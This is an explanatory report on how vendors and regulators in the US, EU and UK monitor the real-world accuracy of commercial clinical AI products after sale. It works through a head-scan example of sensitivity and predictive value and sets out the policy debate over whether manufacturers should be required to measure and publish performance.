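# Vendor monitoring of commercial clinical AI and the gaps in post-market performance reporting

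## What it means to monitor a clinical AI product after it is sold

A clinical AI product is a program trained on data from past patients that helps care for new ones. It may look for bleeding on a head scan or warn that a patient on a ward is getting worse. Monitoring it after sale means repeatedly measuring how often it is right on the patients it now serves. This monitoring is only one possible part of post-market surveillance, which covers everything a manufacturer must do by law to gather and act on experience with a device after sale. A company can answer every complaint and report every injury it hears of without knowing how accurate its product is at any particular hospital.

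### The products and the parties

Image readers mark suspected findings on a scan or X-ray, or move the scan up the radiologist's queue. Risk scores run inside the electronic patient record and update as new vital signs and laboratory results arrive. A well-known example is the sepsis score from Epic, a large vendor of record software. When a patient's score passes a set level, called the alert threshold, the software alerts a nurse or doctor. Note-writing tools, which are newer, listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the visit note, usually with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

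A vendor is the company that develops and sells a product, and a site is a hospital, clinic or health system that uses it. The vendor knows how it built the model and whose data it used. The site holds the records of the patients the product is now used on. A clinician sees the output and decides how to act on it, and that decision affects the patient, who often does not know that software played a part. In the United States, the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether products that count as medical devices may be sold and collects reports of harm once they are on sale.

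### What measuring accuracy requires

Measuring how often a product is right requires three kinds of data about the same patients: the input, the output, and the reference standard. The input is the scan, or the vital signs and laboratory values behind a score, ideally with details such as the make of the scanner. The output is the flag, the score or the draft note. The reference standard is the best available answer to what the patient really had.

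Inputs and outputs pass through the software, so somebody can store them. Obtaining the reference standard usually takes more work. For a head scan, it is the radiologist's final reading, sometimes corrected by a later scan or an operation. A radiologist reads every scan, so the answer exists, but as free text that someone has to match to the product's output. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder. Doctors diagnose it from blood cultures, treatment and the course of the illness, and they disagree about its definition. If staff treat a patient early because of an alert, the patient may never meet that definition, and a useful alert is then counted as false. For a draft note, the reference is what the doctor and patient said, which is lost unless someone keeps the recording.

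### One hospital's year of head scans

Take an imaginary hospital that performs 10,000 head scans a year, 300 of which show a bleed. Its image reader has a sensitivity of 90%, sensitivity being the share of patients with the condition whom the product flags. Its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom the product leaves unflagged, is 95%. The year then looks like this:

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
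|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 270 | 485 | 755 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,215 | 9,245 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The product finds 270 bleeds and misses 30. It also raises 485 false flags, because it wrongly flags 5% of the 9,700 healthy scans, which far outnumber the 300 with bleeds. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 270 out of 755, or about 36%. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan will find no bleed nearly two times in three, even though the product has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

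Overall accuracy is close to useless here. The product is right on 9,485 scans, about 95%, but one that never flagged anything would be right on 97%.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on where the vendor or the site sets the alert threshold. If a lower threshold raises sensitivity to 95% and cuts specificity to 88%, the hospital misses 15 bleeds instead of 30, but it gets 1,164 false flags and the positive predictive value drops to about 20%. To describe a product apart from any one threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the product ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Monitoring the AUROC alone can miss a rise in false alerts. If every patient at a hospital scores a little higher than the patients on whom the vendor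 tuned the threshold, false alerts increase, but the AUROC stays the same because the ranking does not change.

A hospital that collects only part of the data can fill in only part of the table. If the radiologists record only whether each flag was right, the hospital learns its positive predictive value but nothing about the 30 missed bleeds. Those are among 9,245 unflagged scans, roughly one in 308, so a random check of 500 unflagged scans would find one or two. If the hospital has only the product's inputs and outputs, it cannot compute any of these measures, but it can still watch for change. The product flags about 63 scans in an average month. A rise to 90 would mean something had changed, but the cause could be a run of real bleeds, a new scanner or a fault.

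Chance also makes changes in accuracy hard to detect. If a product catches 270 of 300 bleeds, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 86% to 93%. If it catches 27 of the 30 bleeds a small hospital sees in a year, the measured figure is still 90%, but the true one could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. The product could become considerably less accurate at such a hospital, and the hospital might need years of its own data to be sure of the decline.

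Such counts suit products that answer yes or no. An AI-drafted note can omit a drug, invent a symptom or attribute the doctor's words to the patient, so someone has to compare notes with recordings and count each type of error to measure accuracy.

### Why a fixed model does not have a fixed accuracy

A locked model stays the same until the vendor releases an update. Price (2026) notes in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that the FDA had not yet authorised any adaptive system, one that changes its own parameters automatically. The AI devices on the US market are therefore locked, but their accuracy can still change.

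One reason is that performance depends on where a product is used. Suppose the imaginary hospital's image reader moved to a clinic where only 100 of 10,000 scans show a bleed, and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. It would find 90 bleeds and raise 495 false flags, and its positive predictive value would fall from 36% to about 15%. In practice sensitivity and specificity will shift too, because a trauma centre sees large, obvious bleeds and a clinic for older outpatients sees small, faint ones. Price observes that developers find it easier to collect training data at well-funded academic centres than at small rural ones, and that products typically do worse on populations unlike the ones they were trained on. Buyers often cannot tell how far their own patients differ from the training population. Price cites a count by Daniel Windecker and colleagues (2025), which found that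 of the 903 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024, fewer than a third came with performance figures by sex, under a quarter by age, and very few by race or ethnicity.

Working habits also matter, though they affect a product's usefulness more than its accuracy. An alert can help a hospital that has staff to respond to it but go ignored in one that doesn't.

Drift is a change over time in patients, equipment or practice that can alter a product's accuracy. The standard example is the pandemic of 2020, when, as Price recounts, systems that predicted sepsis became much worse because hospital patients suddenly differed from those of a few months before. Most drift is more ordinary, such as when a site buys a new scanner, the laboratory changes a test, the standard of care changes, or clinicians start to behave differently because of the product itself.

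Updates can also change a product after it is sold. A vendor that wants to alter a device normally has to file a new submission with the FDA. It can now instead agree on a predetermined change control plan with the agency, which specifies the permitted changes and how the vendor will test them. In Price's example, a plan for a program that helps clinicians assess skin lesions could let the vendor extend the program to new smartphone cameras after testing, but not sell a version directly to patients.

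The term "locked" fits products built on large language models less well. The same model can answer differently depending on the wording of a prompt or the documents it retrieves, and the company that supplies the underlying model may update it without the vendor having any say. In August 2026 the FDA published a non-binding discussion paper on generative AI devices that addresses this problem. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asked how manufacturers should detect changes in a third party's model. It suggested periodic re-testing on benchmarks and regular clinician review of samples as possible methods. It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterward, and how to divide the monitoring among manufacturers,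 clinicians, health care institutions and others.

### A report of harm is not a measurement

US law requires manufacturers to file an adverse event report when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could do so. The FDA publishes these reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Price points out that even a perfectly working MAUDE would hold only a fraction of the information monitoring needs, because it collects individual failures that someone has recognised, not figures on overall performance.

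Reports to the FDA can miss a decline in a product's performance. Suppose a product's sensitivity slips from 90% to 80% over a year at a hospital that sees 300 bleeds annually. The product now misses 60 bleeds a year instead of 30, and each extra miss looks just like the misses expected at 90% sensitivity. Radiologists catch most of them during their usual reading of the scans, no patient is harmed, and nobody has a reason to write to the FDA. If a patient is harmed and someone files a report, it describes one scan. It doesn't include how many scans the product read that year or how many of them showed bleeds, so readers can't calculate a miss rate. Ten reports about one product and none about another could mean that the first is worse, that more hospitals use it, or that its users report problems more diligently.

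Reports can reveal problems that an accuracy figure misses. David Lyell and colleagues (2023), whom Price cites, found that most reports on AI devices concerned technical faults, but that problems in how people used the device were about four times as likely to end in harm. A clinician can misread the display even when the product is right, and a table comparing the product's flags with actual bleeds won't show that error.

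### Which products count as medical devices

The FDA's powers and the duty to report injuries apply only to products that US law treats as medical devices. The statute defines these broadly, including products intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act narrowed the definition for software. The FDA lists five kinds of software function that the act removed: administrative support, general wellness, electronic patient records, the storage and display of data, and some clinical decision support (software that advises clinicians about a patient's care).

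Decision support software falls outside the device definition only if it passes all four parts of a test, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets for industry. According to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, the first part requires that the software not be intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or monitoring instrument. The other parts require the software to work from ordinary medical information, to support a health professional's decision about care, and to let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

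Software that reads medical images fails the first part of the four-part test, so it is a device. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for the software that flags urgent scans calls it "an image processing device". Risk scores vary. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026) summarises the examples in the FDA's guidance, in which a calculator of long-term risk can fall outside the definition of a device, while software that detects sepsis or stroke from real-time data is a device. A note-writing tool that only drafts the record of a visit generally falls outside the definition, as other administrative and record-keeping software does. If it begins to suggest diagnoses, it has to pass the four-part test. One hospital may therefore run several AI products in the same ward under different rules, and the FDA has no routine source of information about the ones that are not devices.

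The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices, which it updated on 4 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,614 devices on the list at that point, including 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiology, and reports that none uses generative AI. The true total is probably higher, since the FDA finds the devices mainly by searching published summaries for AI-related terms and warns that the list is not comprehensive (FDA, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*).

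Authorisation is limited evidence of how accurate a device will be in use. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 devices (about 96%) came through the 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The two products can be quite different. Price mentions a program for finding abnormal breast tissue on MRI that served as the basis for clearing one that looks for abnormal brain tissue on CT. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices authorised by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Still, the FDA does not regard monitoring after sale as a substitute for review. In April 2026 it refused a petition to exempt some radiology AI from 510(k) review, partly because of variable performance and the limitations of post-market monitoring,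 according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

### The FDA's request for comment

On 30 September 2025, the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how to measure the accuracy of AI devices in use. It followed a November 2024 meeting of the agency's Digital Health Advisory Committee. The FDA wrote that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly through retrospective testing or static benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It sought methods already in large-scale clinical use. Its questions covered performance measures, the tools and data sources behind them, the signs that should trigger a closer look, the effect of users' behaviour on performance, and the obstacles people had met, including protecting patients' privacy. The request proposed no policy, and comments closed on 1 December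 2025.

More than 100 replies came in, and MedTech Dive, a trade news site, found that they differed largely by type of respondent. Device companies and their trade associations asked the FDA to rely on its existing rules and match any monitoring to the product's risk; one association argued that locked models may need no monitoring. Hospitals and surgeons wanted monitoring but said manufacturers should do it. 24x7 reported that the American Hospital Association wanted any new standards to exclude software that does not meet the device definition. Patients asked for stronger reporting that they could see, including notice when a model changes.

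## The view that existing duties on manufacturers are enough

Device companies argue that the law already requires manufacturers to monitor AI products after sale, and that separate rules for AI would cost a good deal and add little safety. Two US trade groups, AdvaMed (the Advanced Medical Technology Association) and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA), make most of this argument. Device companies rarely oppose monitoring itself.

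In its reply to the FDA's request for comment, AdvaMed urged the agency to use existing quality systems and regulatory structures rather than "build new postmarket frameworks uniquely for AI," according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, a trade news report. MDMA wrote that every device already comes with monitoring obligations. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, called the FDA's interest in drift "timely and essential" but said manufacturers already collect device logs and complaints and could build on that work. Masimo, which makes patient monitors, supported matching oversight to risk, as MedTech Dive reported.

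### What the law already requires

Almost every company that sells a medical device in the United States must run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products. Since February 2026, the FDA's rules on these systems (21 CFR Part 820) have followed the international standard ISO 13485. MDMA pointed to the standard's clauses on gathering feedback, handling complaints, controlling products that fail to meet requirements, and using post-market surveillance and other means to improve products.

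Suppose a radiologist at the imaginary hospital tells the vendor that the image reader has missed small bleeds since a new scanner arrived. The vendor must record the complaint and decide whether to investigate it and whether the law requires a report to the FDA. If the vendor traces the fault to the way its model handles the new scanner's images, it must correct the problem and check that the correction worked. The FDA enforces these duties mainly by inspecting companies. According to its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the agency generally does not assess compliance with the quality rules when it reviews a 510(k) submission. RAPS lists complaint handling and feedback among the top problems inspectors have recorded under the new rules, for devices of all kinds.

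Under the FDA's adverse event reporting rules (21 CFR Part 803), a manufacturer has 30 days to tell the agency about a death, serious injury or reportable malfunction after learning of it. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, but they need not report malfunctions, according to *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. A hospital that notices its image reader missing more bleeds therefore has no duty under Part 803 to tell anyone if no patient has been hurt. GAO found that the FDA itself considers this kind of reporting inadequate on its own, because reports are late or incomplete and many events are never reported.

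A company that corrects or withdraws a product to reduce a risk to health must also notify the FDA (21 CFR Part 806). A software recall is often an update. Most recalls are voluntary, though the FDA can order one when a device is likely to cause serious harm or death.

Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act goes further by letting the FDA order a manufacturer to collect new data. The agency can do so for a moderate-risk or high-risk device if a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, if many children will use the device, or if the device stays in the body for over a year or supports life outside a hospital or similar facility. The manufacturer then has 30 days to submit a surveillance plan, and the FDA can generally require up to 36 months of prospective surveillance.

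An order of that kind could make a vendor measure sensitivity at several hospitals, but it is less clear how many AI products would qualify. A missed bleed can kill, but the maker of software that only reorders the radiologist's queue can argue that a radiologist still reads every scan. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), a paper for the Paragon Health Institute, a policy think tank, reports that the FDA has also said its surveillance authority is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such work much. At a conference in October 2026, officials from the FDA's device centre were still talking about restaffing after the previous year's job cuts, according to RAPS's *Tarver*.

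In 2012 Congress told the FDA to monitor devices more actively by extending to them a surveillance system that searches health records and insurance claims for signs of harm. The FDA funded a coordinating centre in 2016, and the data infrastructure was ready in 2021. GAO reported that, as of July 2024, the agency planned to start with two devices by the end of that year. The work is harder because few health records and claims identify the exact device a patient received. The system looks for events like repeat operations and readmissions, so even when it works it is poorly suited to counting the findings that image-reading AI misses.

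### Conditions on a single product

The FDA can also attach a monitoring duty when it authorises a product. In January 2024 it authorised DermaSensor, a handheld device that shines light on a skin lesion to help a primary care doctor decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. The agency required the company to test the device further after sale in patients representative of the US population, including groups in whom melanoma is rare and who had contributed few melanomas to the original studies. This legally obliges the company to measure accuracy in a further study, but not to track it at each clinic that buys the device.

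DermaSensor came through the De Novo pathway, which is for new types of device with low to moderate risk. In its 2025 draft, the FDA says it may make a monitoring plan a "special control" for a new type of device, which later products of the same type must also meet. It may also require a plan as a condition of premarket approval, the pathway for the highest-risk devices. Nearly all AI devices come through the 510(k) pathway, where the agency generally does not require a plan unless one is already a special control for that type of device.

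The draft's wording helps explain why the two sides read the same law differently. The FDA writes that manufacturers "should" have a performance monitoring plan as part of their quality system, and that they "must" monitor performance and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions under Parts 803 and 806. AdvaMed and MDMA can fairly point to a general duty to monitor, but the binding part covers harms and malfunctions, not accuracy.

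### Updates approved in advance

Predetermined change control plans let a vendor release agreed updates without a new submission, which might seem to fill this gap. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the final guidance for AI devices to 18 August 2025. The FDA recommends that a plan also assess the benefits and risks of the intended changes.

Suppose the maker of the image reader expects hospitals to buy a new model of scanner. Its plan might commit it to collecting 500 scans from the new machine that show bleeds, retraining the model, and releasing the update only if sensitivity on separate test scans reaches 88%. The plan requires the vendor to measure accuracy, but before the release and on scans the vendor has assembled. The vendor does not have to propose a plan, and it does not have to run the test unless it makes the change.

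A vendor can voluntarily take on a duty to monitor by writing it into its change control plan, for example by promising to retrain the model if sensitivity at a group of hospitals falls below a set level. These plans mostly make it quicker to fix a fault that somebody has found. The National Health Council, which represents patient groups, sees them as a way to manage changes to AI devices after sale but thinks regulators need additional mechanisms.

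### Whether a locked model needs watching

MDMA's most specific argument concerns locked models. Its chief executive, Mark Leahey, told the FDA that they may carry lower risk and need no post-market monitoring. He wrote that models that keep learning from new data could call for specific monitoring beyond the standard controls. The distinction makes some sense, because the locked model in use is the one the company tested, while a self-updating model may behave in ways nobody tested. But the FDA had authorised no self-updating AI devices as of Price's 2026 review, so the distinction could exempt every AI device on the US market from special monitoring.

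Even a locked model is used on new patients and with new equipment. The FDA's draft guidance gives this as the reason for monitoring AI devices, and warns that testing before sale may not fully control the risk. It also says that users may be slow to notice a decline in performance when a process is highly automated, or when the clinician who sees a prediction is not the one who sees the patient's outcome.

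The quality rules deal awkwardly with performance drift because they require new verification after release when the design changes, and performance can drift without a design change, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. Lenz, a device regulation specialist who writes for a law firm's blog, was discussing generative AI, but the same gap exists for image-reading software whose code has not changed since the hospital bought it.

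Manufacturers can reasonably point out that the FDA accepts they cannot fully control the places where hospitals use their devices, and that a change in conditions does not always endanger patients. Risk management lets a company plan for foreseeable changes. For example, the company can limit the product's labelling to scanners it has tested and use its logs to spot images from other machines, even without knowing which patients had bleeds. This works well for changes in equipment but less well for changes in the patients or in how doctors treat them, which may not be obvious from the logs.

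Coleman and Pencina stand between the industry and its critics. They would leave most AI devices to the existing safety processes and add surveillance only where a device's output is unpredictable and an error could cause real harm. They call output unpredictable if identical inputs can produce different outputs. The hospital's image reader could therefore count as predictable, because it gives the same answer to the same scan every time, and still lose sensitivity when a new scanner produces different scans. For some adaptive devices, they suggest periodic retesting on the manufacturer's original test data. With a locked, predictable model, that test would return the original result however much the hospital's patients had changed.

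### Whether complaints are enough

Complaint handling starts only when someone complains, and the gradual decline described earlier gives nobody an obvious reason to.

The industry responds that the quality rules cover more than complaints. The feedback clause in ISO 13485 requires a company to gather data both during and after production, whether or not a customer has written in, and Olympus's device logs are an example. Critics sometimes underrate this argument, but the clause lets the company decide what data to gather and how often. A vendor that surveys its customers every year and reviews its service logs can reasonably claim to have met it, even though logs without the radiologists' final readings cannot establish how accurate the product is.

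### Sorting products by risk

AdvaMed told the FDA that "there is no one-size-fits all approach" to performance monitoring, and argued that a rigid approach would burden low-risk products without providing meaningful oversight where patients need it most. *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that both trade groups, in comments on the lifecycle draft, asked the agency to confine its recommendations to deep learning, the large neural networks behind most image readers. Simpler models, such as linear regression and decision trees, could then stay under older software guidance.

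Few people dispute that a skin cancer detector deserves closer attention than a program that measures organ size. The American Hospital Association, which wants new duties on manufacturers, also asked the FDA to scale those duties to risk, from periodic revalidation to ongoing surveillance. The Health Innovation Alliance, a coalition that includes patient advocates and providers, wanted the FDA to keep its existing framework but accepted mandatory post-market studies for high-risk devices. The disagreement is mostly about what manufacturers of the riskiest products should have to do.

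Sorting by model complexity is harder to defend. If a laboratory changes its test, a simple regression that uses the result can go wrong just as a neural network can. A simple model used to set the order in which a nurse sees patients may also do more harm than a complex one that cleans up images. The alliance proposed better criteria, including how much a human is involved and how heavily users rely on the output.

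### Duplicate rules, cost and speed

AdvaMed warned the FDA that duplicative or prescriptive monitoring requirements could harm patient safety as well as innovation. The safety concern is plausible because engineers who document the same thing twice have less time to fix faults, and a company may put off a useful update if each one brings more paperwork. Coleman and Pencina add that higher costs would favour rich hospitals over poorer ones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

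MDMA's complaint about duplication is stronger for cybersecurity, where the FDA already has separate guidance, than for performance monitoring. The American College of Radiology pointed out that the FDA's draft encourages monitoring without requiring it, and does not clearly outline mechanisms such as periodic reports or third-party audits. A duty to measure accuracy at intervals would therefore be new. It might still be too expensive, but that is a separate objection that needs cost figures to support it.

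The better industry argument is that a general duty lets a company choose a measure that suits its product, whereas a required measure could mislead. If the FDA made every vendor report positive predictive value, a sepsis score could look less accurate because its alerts led to early treatment that prevented sepsis. Supporters of new rules would have to specify measures product by product, or leave vendors some of the discretion they have now.

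### Where FDA guidance stands in December 2026

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI device lifecycles drew 46 comments. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association asked the agency to revise the draft and take comments again before finalising it. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA put the guidance on its secondary list for fiscal 2026, to be finished if resources allowed. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, head of the agency's device centre, said staff were still working through the comments.

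On 1 October 2026 the FDA moved the draft up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The list also includes a first draft of guidance on generative AI. The agency had published only a discussion paper on generative AI, in August, and the law firm Covington (2026) thought that formal guidance could be several steps away.

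Final guidance would not settle the argument, because FDA guidance is not binding and a vendor could still choose another way to meet the quality rules. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas in the generative AI paper may need new legal authority and the quality rules may need updating too. In late October 2026, a US senator released a draft bill that would give the FDA new powers over AI, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

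## The view that vendors should be required to measure and publish performance

Hospitals, surgeons and patient groups want the law to require more than the quality rules that device companies defend. They want it to make vendors, not clinics, show how well a product works after sale.

The American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and health systems, made the most detailed case. It argued in its letter to the FDA (2025) that hospitals assess the AI tools they use but struggle to find flaws in models they cannot see inside. Rural and safety-net hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI tools at all, and the AHA says many have not deployed any for that reason. It concluded that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell." The American College of Surgeons took a similar position, according to MedTech Dive.

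This argument is stronger on staffing than on expertise. A vendor knows its model better than any hospital does, but it often cannot see the patient's final diagnosis. The AHA also describes AI tools as continually updating themselves. The locked devices on the market do not, but the AHA's concern about drift applies to them too.

The AHA wanted a narrow duty and asked the FDA to exempt administrative tools and decision support software that falls outside the device definition, partly because clinicians may need such a tool for only about six months. A long-term risk calculator could therefore be exempt no matter how many treatment decisions depend on it.

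Andrea Downing, who leads the Light Collective, a non-profit that campaigns for patients' rights in health technology, told the FDA that patients experience a device's error as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed. She wanted evaluations to count these burdens as well as delays and distress, few of which would appear in a table comparing a device's flags with actual bleeds. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who lives with a chronic condition, wanted companies to test products across diverse populations and tell patients how AI figures in decisions about their care. At the FDA's advisory meeting in November 2024, the patient advocate Grace Cordovano said that patients have no idea where AI is used in their care and so can hardly report on it, according to MedTech Dive.

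### Measuring, reporting and publishing

Calls for "monitoring" and "transparency" tend to run together three demands that a law could grant separately.

A duty to measure would require the vendor of the imaginary hospital's image reader to calculate the reader's sensitivity and specificity at set intervals, using scans from hospitals that have bought it. The AHA asked for standards of this kind, with performance metrics and thresholds that trigger closer review. Such a duty could catch a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% that no complaint would reveal. But the vendor could keep the figures to itself, and the FDA would see them only if it inspected the company.

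Vendors with a duty to report would have to send the regulator their performance figures whether or not anyone had been harmed. The AHA's own proposal is weaker. It suggested adding fields to adverse event reports for the algorithm's stability and for mismatches between the training data and a hospital's patients. Those fields would help explain failures that somebody had already noticed, but the FDA would not know how many scans the product had read, so Price's objection to MAUDE would still apply.

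If vendors had to publish performance figures, a hospital choosing between two AI image readers could look up how each had performed elsewhere, and a patient could ask why the local clinic uses the weaker one. The AHA asked vendors only to keep their users informed about ongoing performance, not to publish it. Patient groups wanted monitoring that patients themselves could follow.

The American College of Radiology proposed a fourth arrangement, in which hospitals would validate a product on site with the manufacturer's help, and the FDA would review the manufacturer's plan for providing that help.

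### Europe's Medical Device Regulation

Supporters of stricter duties can point to the European Union, whose Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. Its surveillance rules start with a written plan for each device, which must set out how the manufacturer will gather data and which indicators and threshold values it will use to keep reassessing the device's benefits and risks. This is close to what the AHA wants, except that the manufacturer chooses the indicators and thresholds.

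Article 83 then requires the manufacturer to actively gather and analyse information on the device's quality, performance and safety throughout its life, in proportion to the risk. This includes clinical follow-up, the continuous collection of clinical data from routine use. Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* that such data can confirm or update a product's diagnostic accuracy. Never checking accuracy is therefore harder for an EU vendor to justify than for an American one. But the regulation does not specify that the maker of an image reader must calculate sensitivity, or how many scans it must use.

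Article 88 adds a duty with no close American counterpart. The manufacturer must report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents if the increase could affect the balance of benefits and risks. The regulation's definition of an incident includes a deterioration in performance, so a rise from 30 missed bleeds a year to 60 could count even if radiologists caught every one. But somebody has to tell the manufacturer about the misses, and radiologists who catch a bleed the software missed have little reason to report it.

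Vendors must generally report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, compared with a general limit of 30 days in the United States. The deadlines are shorter for deaths and threats to public health.

Manufacturers of moderate-risk (class IIa) and higher-risk (classes IIb and III) devices must also write a periodic safety update report. It summarises the surveillance data, the main findings of the clinical follow-up and any corrective action. It also estimates how many people the device is used on and, where practicable, how often it is used. American injury reports lack these usage figures. Manufacturers update the report every year for classes IIb and III and at least every two years for class IIa. The authorities and notified bodies, which are private organisations that governments authorise to assess devices, can read the report, but the public cannot. The regulation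 requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices.

The regulation therefore meets much of the demand for reporting, some of the demand for measurement and little of the demand for publication. Dutch inspectors have examined how fully manufacturers comply. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers update their periodic reports less often.

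### Article 72 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds a monitoring duty specific to AI. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy. Most AI devices that need a notified body's approval count as high-risk. Vendors can build the required monitoring plan into the surveillance systems they already run.

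Hospitals must also use the system as instructed, monitor its operation, report risks and serious incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months. In *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) applied both laws to a hypothetical deployment of software that rules out prostate cancer on MRI scans without a radiologist. They sorted the duties into ten groups. The two laws' requirements for surveillance planning overlap almost completely, but only the device regulation requires trend reporting of non-serious incidents, and human oversight is covered almost only by the AI Act. They concluded that manufacturers carry the main responsibility but depend on evidence from hospitals.

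Article 72 does not yet bind device makers. The Act's high-risk rules were due to cover AI in regulated products from August 2027, but a 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed this to August 2028. According to Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the amendment also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where sector law gives equivalent protection, and medical device law is an obvious candidate. Products already on sale when the rules start will mostly be exempt unless the vendor changes the design significantly, so a locked image reader could stay exempt for years.

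The European Society of Radiology wants users to get more performance information than either law gives them. It put 13 draft recommendations to a panel of 14 experts, and Cuocolo and colleagues report that 12 reached the required 75% agreement. The society wants providers to show users a product's baseline accuracy, with confidence intervals, on a platform that also displays current performance data. Providers should review the data every 6 to 12 months and present the results, and any hospital using the product should be able to request aggregate figures. The recommendations call for disclosure to customers, not to the public. An earlier survey by the society suggests that few of those customers are ready to use the information. Only 29% of people working with AI devices said they were familiar with the device regulation and post-market surveillance.

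### Great Britain since June 2025

Great Britain's new surveillance rules for medical devices took effect on 16 June 2025. They closely resemble the EU's rules, which Northern Ireland follows. Manufacturers need a surveillance plan for each device, must report most serious incidents within 15 days, and must look for trends in less serious ones. Makers of moderate-risk and high-risk devices write periodic safety update reports, and makers of the lowest-risk devices write a simpler report. The rules cover all devices and do not single out AI, so they impose no specific duty to measure sensitivity.

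Regulatory changes aimed at AI were still in progress in 2026. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator, had set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise it on regulating AI in healthcare. In October 2026 American and British officials were still discussing how to build frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Harvey (2026), in the pharmaceutical trade article *Sharp focus*, wrote that the UK, the EU and the US had each spent the year moving oversight of medical AI from approval into real-world use. He thought this could benefit patients and developers, but only if somebody enforced and funded the monitoring.

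### Market access in return for data

Regulators can also offer vendors concessions in exchange for performance data. In December 2025 the FDA announced TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), a pilot for digital health devices that help manage chronic conditions. It runs alongside ACCESS, a Medicare model that ties payment to patients' results. The FDA planned to select up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Those selected can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorisation, while they collect and report data on how their devices perform in use. A company that stops supplying data risks having those requirements enforced, which gives it a stronger reason to measure than any general quality rule does.

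Utah has gone further with a product that acts on its own. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review reported that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

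If the physician found no errors among the first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without an error, it could still be about 0.6%, which may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for blood thinners. The reference standard is also a doctor's opinion of the prescription, so it does not show whether the patient's skin improved or whether the rash was acne. The weekly sample is arguably the most valuable part of the scheme because it continues after the early scrutiny ends, when performance would have had time to drift.

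The AHA proposed a milder exchange, in which the FDA could clear several uses of the same technology under fewer applications if the vendor submitted a detailed monitoring plan. These exchanges work best with vendors who want something from the regulator. A company that has sold its image reader since 2021 and plans no changes to it has little to gain from them.

### The FDA's August 2026 paper on generative AI

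In its discussion paper on generative AI devices, published on 18 August 2026, the FDA raised the same idea of accepting less certainty before sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency's reason is that a device that accepts open-ended questions can receive too many possible inputs for the usual testing on a representative sample. Lenz doubts that the agency will follow through. The FDA has already offered, in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, to let post-market data fill gaps, and in her experience it has been reluctant to do so.

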